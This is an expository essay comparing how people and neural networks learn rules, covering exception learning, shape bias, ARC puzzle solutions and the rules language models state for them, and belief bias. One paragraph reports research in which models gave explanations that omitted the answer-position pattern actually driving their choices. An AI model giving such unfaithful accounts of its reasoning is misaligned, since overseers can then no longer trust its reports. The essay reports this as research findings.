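Suppose berries are poisonous only if they are both red and shiny. A forager who gets ill from one may decide to avoid all red berries. This keeps him safe, but he never finds out that dull red berries are good to eat. If he had wrongly believed that all red berries were safe, he would have eaten another shiny red one and learned otherwise. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a berry he leaves on the bush produces no error to learn from, because he observes no outcome.

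*The road not taken* (2026) describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two equally good options. The researchers first showed one option more often, which gave people the false impression that the choice between them affected the outcome. When both options won points 25% of the time, people tried them about evenly and lost the false impression. When both won 75% of the time, people tended to settle on one early and kept their bias until the end, because frequent success gave them little reason to check the other option.

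Avoidance has similar effects in models of animals and of anxiety. In the simulations in *Predator or provider*, animals that gave a lot of weight to recent encounters soon learned to avoid people if any were dangerous, and once their avoidance was complete, they couldn't unlearn it. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* gives the example of a woman who is anxious about coffee shops and stays away from them, so nothing corrects her fear. Avoidance can preserve a belief like this, but it doesn't explain how the belief developed.

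In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants usually chose to learn more about the options they knew least. They avoided those options when overall uncertainty was especially high, perhaps because familiar ones took less effort to think about.

A network can fall into this kind of trap if its decisions determine its future training data. For example, a lender's model may wrongly reject everyone in a certain occupation. The lender then never sees whether those applicants would have repaid, so retraining on the approved loans can't correct the error. Approving a few of the rejected applicants at random would provide the missing evidence. A network that learns from labelled pictures can't fall into the trap, because it receives the right label whatever it answers.

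## What people and networks learn from the same examples

People and networks are easiest to compare when both see the right answer after every trial, because then neither can avoid evidence against a wrong rule. The closest match so far is the bug experiment in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Jirko Rubruck, Alice Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Christopher Summerfield), which paired each of 207 people with a network trained on the same trials.

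### A rule with two exceptions

Participants had to learn which of eight bugs were good and which were bad. The bugs differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two options for each. A single feature gave the right answer for six of the eight. For example, if round wings usually meant good and double wings usually meant bad, the exceptions might be the two bugs with a striped body and long antennae. The one with round wings would be bad and the one with double wings would be good.

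A learner that goes by the wings alone therefore labels 75% of the bugs correctly. Using only the body or only the antennae gives 50%, the same as guessing. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, measured the complexity of such rules by their sensitivity, which is the number of features that would change a bug's label if switched one at a time. The average over the eight bugs is 1 for the wing rule, because only the wings matter, and 2 for the rule with exceptions.

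Participants in the 2026 experiment had 240 training trials with feedback, in five blocks of 48. Sixty of these trials showed exceptions, and the three groups differed only in when the exceptions came. One group had 12 in every block. The simple-to-complex group had 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 in successive blocks, and the complex-to-simple group had the same numbers in reverse. Everyone then classified each bug twice without feedback.

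The networks had three inputs (one for each feature), a hidden layer of 32 units, and one output. Their weights started near zero and changed after every trial. To find out what people and networks had learned, the researchers checked which of several strategies best fitted each person's or network's answers, allowing for random slips. The table gives the share of people and networks that fitted each strategy best in the final test.

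| Exceptions | People: rule alone | People: rule plus exceptions | Networks: rule alone | Networks: rule plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few at first, then more | 22% | 65% | 19% | 51% |
| The same number in every block | 30% | 44% | 40% | 41% |
| Many at first, then fewer | 57% | 19% | 58% | 29% |

Both people and networks mastered the exceptions most often when these came late and least often when they came early. Late exceptions helped people about twice as much as they helped networks (21 percentage points against 10). The order also affected the rest of each group differently. With late exceptions, 13% of people and 29% of networks used some other strategy or answered at random.

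Both people and networks also showed a simplicity bias. When the exceptions were evenly spread, people got 44% of them right in the first block. This is worse than guessing, as you would expect if many people were applying the wing rule to every bug. By the third block, 30 of the 63 people in this group were using the rule alone and 16 were using the rule plus exceptions. The networks typically passed 60% accuracy on the ordinary bugs after 48 trials, but needed 144 trials to do so on the exceptions.

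People using only the rule were more likely to master the exceptions in the next block than people using another strategy (30% against 12%). The simple rule may therefore be a step towards the full solution, although quick learners may just reach both sooner.

These comparisons are between groups. Across the experiment, the share of people using each strategy differed on average by 9 percentage points from the share of networks using it when both saw the examples in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the networks among the three orders, the difference rose only to 12 points. The order mattered, but much of the resemblance did not depend on it.

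The last block may also explain part of the effect. Half the bugs that the simple-to-complex group saw in that block were exceptions, while the complex-to-simple group saw none. The researchers checked for this in the networks by adding a final block with the same mix for all of them. The harm from early exceptions then disappeared, so it had come from forgetting. The benefit of late exceptions shrank from 6.3 percentage points of accuracy to 4.0. People didn't get this extra block, so some of their improvement may reflect what they had seen most recently.

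The test used the same eight bugs as the training, which participants had already seen about 30 times each. Someone who had memorised eight labels would give the same answers as someone who had learned a rule and its exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues came closer to a shifted test in 2025, when they taught 87 people a similar task with bees and then hid one feature of each bee. In the new test, 20 people who had learned more than a simple rule, and could have started from any of the three features, tended to rely on the feature they had used most during learning. This suggests that people may fall back on a simple rule even after learning a better one, but the group was small.

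### How a network loses features it doesn't use

The hidden layer turns each bug into 32 numbers, so the eight bugs are eight points in a 32-dimensional space. The network learns the wings first, so after the first block of trials the points differ almost entirely along one line, with round wings towards one end and double wings towards the other. Each exception is at the end where most bugs belong to the other category. The body and antennae barely affect the 32 numbers, so the gradients for those features are weak.

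The researchers measured this loss, which they call compression, with the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where λ_i is how much the points vary along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the variation lies along one line, the ratio is 1. If it is split equally between two directions, the ratio is 2, and if it is split 90 to 10, the ratio is 1.22.

By the end of training, the ratio averaged 2.37 in networks trained with late exceptions and 2.27 in those trained with evenly spread ones. Networks with higher ratios were much better at classifying the exceptions (a correlation of 0.70). This correlation is partly built into the task, because a network that arranges the bugs only by their wings can't classify the exceptions correctly. A more informative result is that late exceptions increased the distance between the two exceptions in the hidden layer without changing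 how far apart the wings put the ordinary bugs.

The researchers had no such measure for people, so they used response times. When exceptions were evenly spread, people answered them as quickly as other bugs for the first two blocks, then took 8 to 11% longer. They had evidently begun to treat the exceptions differently, but they could have done this either by paying attention to the neglected features again or by remembering two particular bugs.

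If late exceptions help learners recover lost features, they should help more when learners have lost more. The second experiment tested this with 1,027 people and the same number of networks. All the learners first spent 270 trials on bugs of another colour. One feature decided the label for some learners, while a combination of two features decided it for the others. For example, round wings with a heart-patterned body and double wings with a striped body were both good, while the other two combinations were bad. Neither feature predicts the label alone in the two-feature task, so a learner has to keep track of both. Everyone then learned a rule with exceptions, as in the first experiment, and the exceptions were either evenly spread or late.

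The networks' participation ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. Late exceptions then raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature task and 1.8 points after the two-feature task. People showed a similar pattern (see table).

| Earlier task | Exceptions evenly spread | Exceptions late |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 42% | 79% |
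| Two features together | 51% | 73% |

*Share of people using the rule plus exceptions in the last training block.*

The researchers also repeated the experiment with networks whose hidden layers were frozen. In these networks, late exceptions helped by about 11 points whichever task came first, which supports the idea that the earlier task matters because it alters the hidden layer. But late exceptions helped these networks, which had lost no features, more than they helped networks that had, so recovering lost features can't be the whole explanation. The frozen networks also started with much larger weights, so freezing may not be the only cause of the difference.

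Attention may be the equivalent in people. Response times suggested that people increasingly attended to the relevant feature during the one-feature task and neglected the other two. Those who did this most also benefited most from late exceptions. However, a person can decide to look at the antennae again, while a network always receives the antennae as input and has to rebuild the weights that use them.

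The networks' task was easier in one respect, because they received three numbers, for the wings, body and antennae, whereas people had to pick out these features from a picture. The researchers also chose the networks' learning rate and hidden-layer noise from 35 combinations to match people's average accuracy, and made 30% of the networks' answers random. The similar learning curves therefore partly result from this fitting. The effect of order is more robust, since introducing exceptions late improved accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations. The second experiment kept the same settings and refitted only the share of random answers.

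The benefit of showing exceptions late may be specific to this kind of task. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* notes that the order of examples usually makes little difference to networks that learn from labels. Late exceptions made the networks slightly worse at the ordinary bugs, while people improved on both the ordinary bugs and the exceptions. If exceptions are rare enough, the networks' losses on ordinary bugs can cancel out the benefit. Song and colleagues found in 2026 that late exceptions helped adults but not children, so the benefit may not be general even in people. The researchers think adults may have more to unlearn.

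In the bug task, the simplest rule also used the only feature that was informative by itself, so a learner biased towards simple rules would start the same way as one that just followed the statistics. An experiment can tell them apart only if it makes the feature people prefer less reliable than another.

### When another feature is more reliable than shape

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) used pictures of invented objects in *Feature blindness*. Each object consisted of small coloured patches that formed five straight segments, and the layout of the segments was the object's shape. There were five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each category had its own shape and a second distinguishing feature. The second feature was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place in Experiment 1, the colour of one segment in Experiment 2, the average patch size in Experiment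 3, and the colour of the whole object in Experiment 4.

Each version had 25 participants, who did 300 training trials with feedback and saw each picture for one second. Some test pictures had both features of a category, while others combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another. Others had only the shape, and still others had scattered segments with only the second feature.

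At first, both features were always reliable, and people scored between 70% and 89% when both were present. But in Experiments 1 to 3, they had learned only the shapes, so they scored 20 to 24%, no better than guessing, when they had to rely on the second feature. The researchers gave the same task to ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. In most of the experiments, it learned something about both features, but it relied more on the second and tended to follow it when the two conflicted.

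The researchers then made shape less reliable. One in five training pictures had scattered segments and no meaningful shape, but all of them had the second feature. The network now relied almost entirely on the second feature. In Experiments 1 to 3, people still scored only 18 to 24% on it. They could ignore it and still do well in training, because someone who went by shape and guessed when there wasn't one would be right 84% of the time.

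Experiment 4 was different because the colour of the whole object is easy to see. When both features were reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. People may have responded to the difference in reliability here, but the groups are too small to be sure. Nearly everyone settled on one feature and learned little about the other, much as cue competition would predict, whereas a statistical model with no prior preferences would have learned both.

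Shape also wasn't the only reason people missed the other features. In Experiment 5, none of the pictures had a meaningful shape, and each group of 10 people had only one feature to learn.

| Only useful feature | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 99% |
| Average size of the patches | 52% |
| Colour of one segment | 21% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17% |

The network learned all four features. In Experiment 6, the researchers told new participants which feature to use, pointed it out in examples, showed each picture for three seconds and paid a larger bonus. The participants still couldn't learn from the colour of one segment or from a single patch. They could see these features, since people in a pilot study could remember a patch's location and point to it in another picture.

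Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task demands too much of people's memory. To find out which segment colour goes with a category, a person has to remember five colours and compare them with those in earlier pictures. Part of the difference between people and the network may therefore come from how much they can keep track of, rather than from which features they prefer.

Earlier researchers had made networks rely more on shape by training them on pictures with altered textures. Malhotra and colleagues repeated their own experiments with one of these networks. It used shape better when both features were reliable. But despite its earlier preference for shape, it too switched to the second feature in the new task when that feature was more reliable. This also happened when they let only the last of its 50 layers change.

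Unlike the bug experiment, this one did not give people and networks the same trials. The network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving. Its preference for the second feature appeared early in training, so the extra practice probably didn't cause it. But Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for every difference and that some people might have switched to the more reliable feature with much more training. People also already had years of experience recognising real objects by shape.

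Either rule could be a shortcut, because the network would fail if the segments lost their colours, and people would fail if the segments were scattered.

### Shape in newer vision models

Older networks did not use shape the way people do. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, altered pictures to keep the small edges but remove the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed the small details of an outline and kept its overall shape, the networks failed and people had no difficulty.

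Since 2019, researchers have often used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A learner's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias is about 96%.

Some newer models have a similar bias. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, all image generators that the researchers used to classify pictures. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, scored between 53% and 74% when answering questions about the pictures, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). Most scored higher than CLIP ViT-L/14, which supplies the visual part of many such models and scored about 60%.

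So neural networks don't inevitably prefer texture. But these tests use familiar objects and don't require the model to learn anything. They therefore don't address the finding by Malhotra and colleagues, whose retrained network also preferred shape until a new task rewarded something else.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on objects with invented names. A model saw one picture of a named object and then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. The researchers changed features such as shape, texture and background in up to 20 steps. Thirty people also rated 800 of these pairs, giving 2,400 ratings in total.

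Changing an object's structure made the name less acceptable to both people and models than changing its texture did. The models also applied names too widely, accepting altered objects that people rejected. In a related test, the models were less likely to use a new name for a familiar object, such as a chair, than for one that resembled nothing real.

This is evidence of a shared preference for shape, but the models had only one example, so no feature could be more reliable than another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the preference would persist in the face of contrary evidence. The researchers also checked 100 of the more elaborate altered pictures by hand and found that 18 were faulty.

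### Children and networks with few labels

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared a convolutional network with 24 children aged five to seven. Both learned categories of invented objects, such as "modis", based on size, shape or surface pattern. They saw six pairs of objects, with one, three or all six pairs labelled, and then had to recognise new members of the category.

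Qiu and Leong also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. When the two objects came from different categories, those in an easy pair differed only in the feature that mattered, while those in a hard pair also differed in other ways. The table gives accuracy with one labelled pair and with six.

| Category depends on | Children, easy pairs | Network, easy pairs | Children, hard pairs | Network, hard pairs |
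|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 56%, 48% | 100%, 100% |
| Shape | 100%, 96% | 53%, 80% | 79%, 90% | 60%, 60% |
| Pattern | 100%, 100% | 68%, 90% | 81%, 82% | 72%, 93% |

Size was the hardest feature for the children but the easiest for the network, for which shape was the hardest. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall. They helped the network, but for shape they helped only when the pairs were easy to compare. Pairs that were hard to compare lowered the children's accuracy by about 20 percentage points overall and had no consistent effect on the network's.

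The exact percentages deserve caution. Each child learned six categories, and the experiment had 18 combinations of conditions, so each figure for children comes from only about eight children. The children and the network also seem to have been scored differently. The children's score was the share of the category's members that they identified, so a child who chose every object would have scored 100%. The network also lost marks for accepting objects from outside the category.

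For unlabelled pairs, Qiu and Leong also gave the network a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The network went through its training 200 times, too. Comparisons within each group are therefore safer than direct comparisons between the children and the network, and they still show that size and shape ranked in opposite order for the two.

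### A preferred feature or a resemblance to examples

A learner can give a wrong answer about a new object because it prefers the wrong feature or because it judges the object by its overall resemblance to earlier examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a way to separate these causes. In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", regardless of shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle.

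| Training set | Training examples | Answer from a single rule | Answer from overall resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond is a dax, purple circle is a fep | Depends on the preferred feature | Depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | Green diamond is a dax, purple diamond is a fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | As in zero shot, plus purple circle is a fep | Dax | Undecided |

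In the cue conflict set, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which one the learner prefers. In the other two sets, both names are used for diamonds, so only colour can explain the labels. The purple circle in the last set doesn't change this rule, but it gives a learner that goes by resemblance a reason to call the green circle a fep.

Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures. Preference for a feature is accuracy after cue-conflict training minus 0.5, so 0 means no preference and a negative number means a preference for the irrelevant feature. Reliance on examples is accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial-exposure training.

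One test of the measures used a small text network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review. After training in the cue-conflict condition, accuracy was 19.7%, so the network relied much more on the word than on the review's sentiment. Accuracy was 84% after zero-shot training but only 30.1% after partial-exposure training.

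Suppose the network first trains on positive and negative reviews without the word "film". If it then also trains on negative reviews that contain the word, it may start to misjudge positive reviews that contain it. This can happen even though every added review is labeled correctly and fits the original rule.

The same thing happened with a network trained to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. Researchers tested it on blond men, whom it had not seen in training. It was right 75% of the time when its training pictures also left out blond women, and 60% when they included blond women. Including blond women creates a correlation between being blond and being a woman, but other training sets with an equally strong correlation lowered accuracy much less, so correlation alone can't explain the effect.

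Dasgupta and colleagues did not test people. They rely on earlier research for their claim that people usually answer "dax" after partial exposure. The same literature contains evidence that people sometimes judge by resemblance. The study's results show that networks can make this kind of error even without a preference for the wrong feature, but they do not show how often people make it.

### Order of learning and choice of cue

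In the bug experiments, people and networks learned rules in largely the same order. The experiments with invented objects mainly tested which feature learners choose, and there people and convolutional networks differed. These results are compatible because learners can all start with the simplest rule even if that rule differs between them. In Qiu and Leong's study, children learned shape from one labelled pair, while the network learned size. Both may have started with the feature that was easiest for them to learn. The bug task couldn't show such a difference because the networks received all three features as numbers of equal magnitude.

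If this is right, a network with more human-like features should make more human-like choices. In 2024, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested something close to this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. Each of 91 people sorted 120 photographs into two categories, with feedback. Depending on the group, the categories reflected how metallic, food-related or animal-related the objects were. No photograph appeared twice, so people couldn't succeed by memorising them.

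The researchers then passed the same photographs through 86 already trained networks. Without changing the networks, they trained a simple linear classifier on each one's output, adding one photograph at a time. Sixteen networks predicted people's choices better than the feature that defined the categories did. Fourteen of those were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Networks trained on more images also tended to predict people's choices better. The features a network has already learned therefore affect how closely its later learning resembles a person's.

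Training can also increase a network's preference for shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks whose training imitated the development of human vision relied on shape more than a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. The latter's reliance on shape was well below the human range. However, the comparison used only one trained network for each method. It also used familiar objects, so the preference could still disappear in a new task that favours another feature, as it did in Malhotra and colleagues' retrained network.

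## How people and language models solve the same abstract puzzles

In the experiments with bugs and invented objects, researchers had to infer a learner's rule from its answers. With language models, as with people, they can also ask for the rule in words. Researchers have done this to examine the rules behind scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a solver can work out a new rule from a few examples.

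### A puzzle and three rules for it

ARC puzzles vary a lot in what they require. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in total. A solver who understands a concept should be able to handle all its variations.

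One puzzle shows pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair contains several coloured objects, and the second is the same except that the top and bottom objects are gone. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. One person described the rule as "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only."

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three language models and asked for both the grid and the rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule as the person. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

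Gemini could use colour numbers because researchers usually give models the grids as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for ten colours. The digits are arbitrary labels, but unlike colours they have an order, which can mislead a model. In an invented puzzle, the row 2, 5, 8 becomes 5, and the row 1, 3, 9 becomes 3. "Take the middle one" and "take the second-smallest number" both fit, but for the row 7, 4, 9, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 7. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of the second rule, because it relies on a surface feature that exists only in the text.

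### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. They compared the models with the people in Moskvichev and colleagues' study, who had worked with pictures. The table shows results for first attempts when the models could write and run Python code. The shares of intended rules for text are calculated from the published percentages.

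| | Correct grid, text | Intended rule, text | Correct grid, image | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| People | – | – | 73% | at least 54% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 slightly outscored people. But about 27% of its correct grids, and the same share of Gemini's, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

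The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave with their correct answers. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9%. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That seems unlikely, but the gap between people and o3 could be smaller than it looks.

The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when the model stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, so many of the unintended rules were shortcuts.

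A few more test grids would not always expose a rule based on surface features. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Covered shapes show fewer cells, so this rule worked on the examples and would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail on a stack whose bottom shape filled the largest share of its rectangle.

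Accuracy also exaggerates the difference between o3 and Claude. When the puzzles were presented as text, both stated the intended rule for about 57% of the tests, although o3 got far more grids right. Some of Claude's errors were only in the format of its answers. Without Python, its score rose from 60% to 73% when other formats were accepted.

The comparison with people has a more basic problem, because the people never saw the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from text, which nobody had tested. They also found that people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This too could be partly because people looked at a picture and models read a table of numbers.

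### When the rule is right and the grid is wrong

The models did much worse with images, but the accuracy of their rules fell less than the accuracy of their grids. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or placed an object slightly off. These visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 6% to 29%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids. So a low score on these puzzles can mean that a model misread the picture, even if it understood the rule. People can also understand a rule and still give a wrong answer. In the study by Moskvichev and colleagues, people's average accuracy across the concepts rose from 73% on the first attempt to about 91% within three attempts. Some of that increase may come from correcting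 slips in drawing the grid.

Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of the original 482 human participants for failing very simple puzzles or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. Excluding them makes sense in a study of what people can do, but it raises the human scores.

### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A solver could reach an answer in one way and describe another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether the models' grids followed from their stated rules. When the puzzles were given as text, the grids matched the rules in 92 to 98% of the cases that could be checked. However, when two rules give the same grid, a match can't show which one the model used. For example, a model could choose 5 from 2, 5, 8 because it is the second-smallest number, but say that it chose the middle one. A match is better evidence when the grid is wrong, because few rules lead to any particular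 wrong grid.

The rules the models stated also varied between attempts. Each model tried 48 of the tests three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally approaches a puzzle.

Beger and colleagues did not run the same check on people, who described their rules only after solving a puzzle. People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

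Language models can rely on surface features such as the position of an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. ARC puzzles are less susceptible to this kind of influence because a preference for one position isn't enough to construct a whole grid.

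### Rules reconstructed from wrong answers

Wrong answers can reveal an unstated rule, as Benny's decimals did. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to thousands of wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles. The answers came from 1,387 people and two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that applied the correct rule. They had another language model change up to eight lines so that the program would produce a particular wrong answer. They then ran the altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing a mismatch of one or two cells on larger grids.

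In one puzzle, the solver has to paint the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that painted the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues found matching programs for 49% of people's wrong answers and 51 to 63% of the models'. These programs tended to be shorter than the correct ones. The method is biased toward short programs because edits can remove lines but not add them, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers for comparison. On the puzzles with handwritten programs, the programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% for correct answers.

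The models' errors were also simpler than the correct rules, especially when the models reasoned less. In the table, accuracy covers all 400 puzzles. The other measures cover only the 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | How much shorter error programs were than comparison programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% |
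| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% |

The most common error for both people and models was to use the wrong feature, such as position instead of oddness. It accounted for 45% of people's reconstructed errors and 43 to 64% of the models'.

LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models settle for a rule that explains enough of the evidence. However, only about 23% of people's reconstructed errors came from programs that reproduced even one of the examples, so the other 77% are hard to explain this way. Some people may have found the right rule and applied it badly, or the program may not match the rule they used. In a test with 148 deliberately created errors, the reconstruction method recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time.

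The evidence about the order of examples is also ambiguous. When people's rules fitted only some of the examples, they fitted the first ones more often than the last. People may have stopped checking early, but puzzle designers may also tend to put simpler examples first.

People and models made similar kinds of errors but found different puzzles difficult. The rank correlation between people's success on each puzzle and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between versions of the models. A statistical classifier could tell people's errors from those of the weaker versions, but not reliably from those of the two versions that outscored people. Stronger models may make more human-like errors, or the classifier's simple counts of program operations may have missed the differences.

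### Newer scores

The best models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% in late 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The best scores on that set passed 90% in 2026.

The 100% human score often quoted for ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average person's accuracy is 60%, so the best models now do much better than a typical person. These scores don't show how often the models use the intended rules, and the studies by Beger and LeGris examined the rules that weaker models used.

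ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games whose goals solvers have to work out by exploring. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September with the standard test set-up.

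The test set-up makes a large difference to a model's score. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that became too long. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if they were not developed for the test and are available to all users. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the model lost track of what it had already worked out.

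### Changing the symbols

High scores can also depend on a familiar format. Chollet and colleagues noticed that a version of Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle, although their prompt contained no colour names and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned ARC's standard colour code in training.

Beger and colleagues tested how much the format mattered by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@". GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, the original set, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 15%, averaged over the two runs. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so the model relied partly on something about the digits. It may have used numerical shortcuts, or the unfamiliar symbols may just have been harder for it to read. The test, which the researchers call preliminary,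 doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier dispute over letter puzzles raised the same question. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl", because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched people on puzzles like this. Critics replied that the model might have relied on familiarity with the alphabet.

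Researchers can test whether solvers rely on the familiar alphabet by inventing another one. Suppose it begins h, q, c, t, m, b. If "hqc" changes to "hqt", then "qct" should change to "qcm". In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West used an invented alphabet and made some puzzles move letters by two places instead of one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols, and checked separately that solvers understood the new order. In both studies, the changes made the GPT models less accurate but had little effect on people. Lewis and Mitchell found that people also struggled with more complex puzzles, even in the ordinary alphabet.

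Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' problem was counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate the current letter and count forward. When GPT-4 could run code to do this, it performed at roughly human level. This supports their explanation, since the model still had to work out what the code should do. But people didn't need code, so the original result still shows that GPT-4 was worse than people at applying a familiar relation to unfamiliar symbols.

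Lewis and Mitchell also asked people and GPT models which of two stories was the better analogy for a third. The order of the options affected the models' choices but not people's, and rewording the stories may also have affected the models more than people. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may not make the same errors.

### Believable conclusions

Changing the symbols in a puzzle doesn't change its logic, and neither does changing the subject of an argument. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, because needing water doesn't make something a flower. The flaw is easier to see when "horses" replaces "roses". The subject matter is the surface feature, and the form of the argument is the deep structure.

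Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this effect in 1983 by asking people whether conclusions followed logically from the statements given.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Both logic and belief affected people's answers. People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable, but they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Belief also had a larger effect when the argument was invalid. Some people may have judged whether the conclusion was true instead of whether it followed from the premises, much as a child may add up the sheep and goats in a word problem because that seems to be what the teacher wants.

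Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues later gave similar arguments to several language models and found the same general pattern, with the models judging arguments more accurately when logic and belief supported the same answer. These models predate those that reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to current systems.

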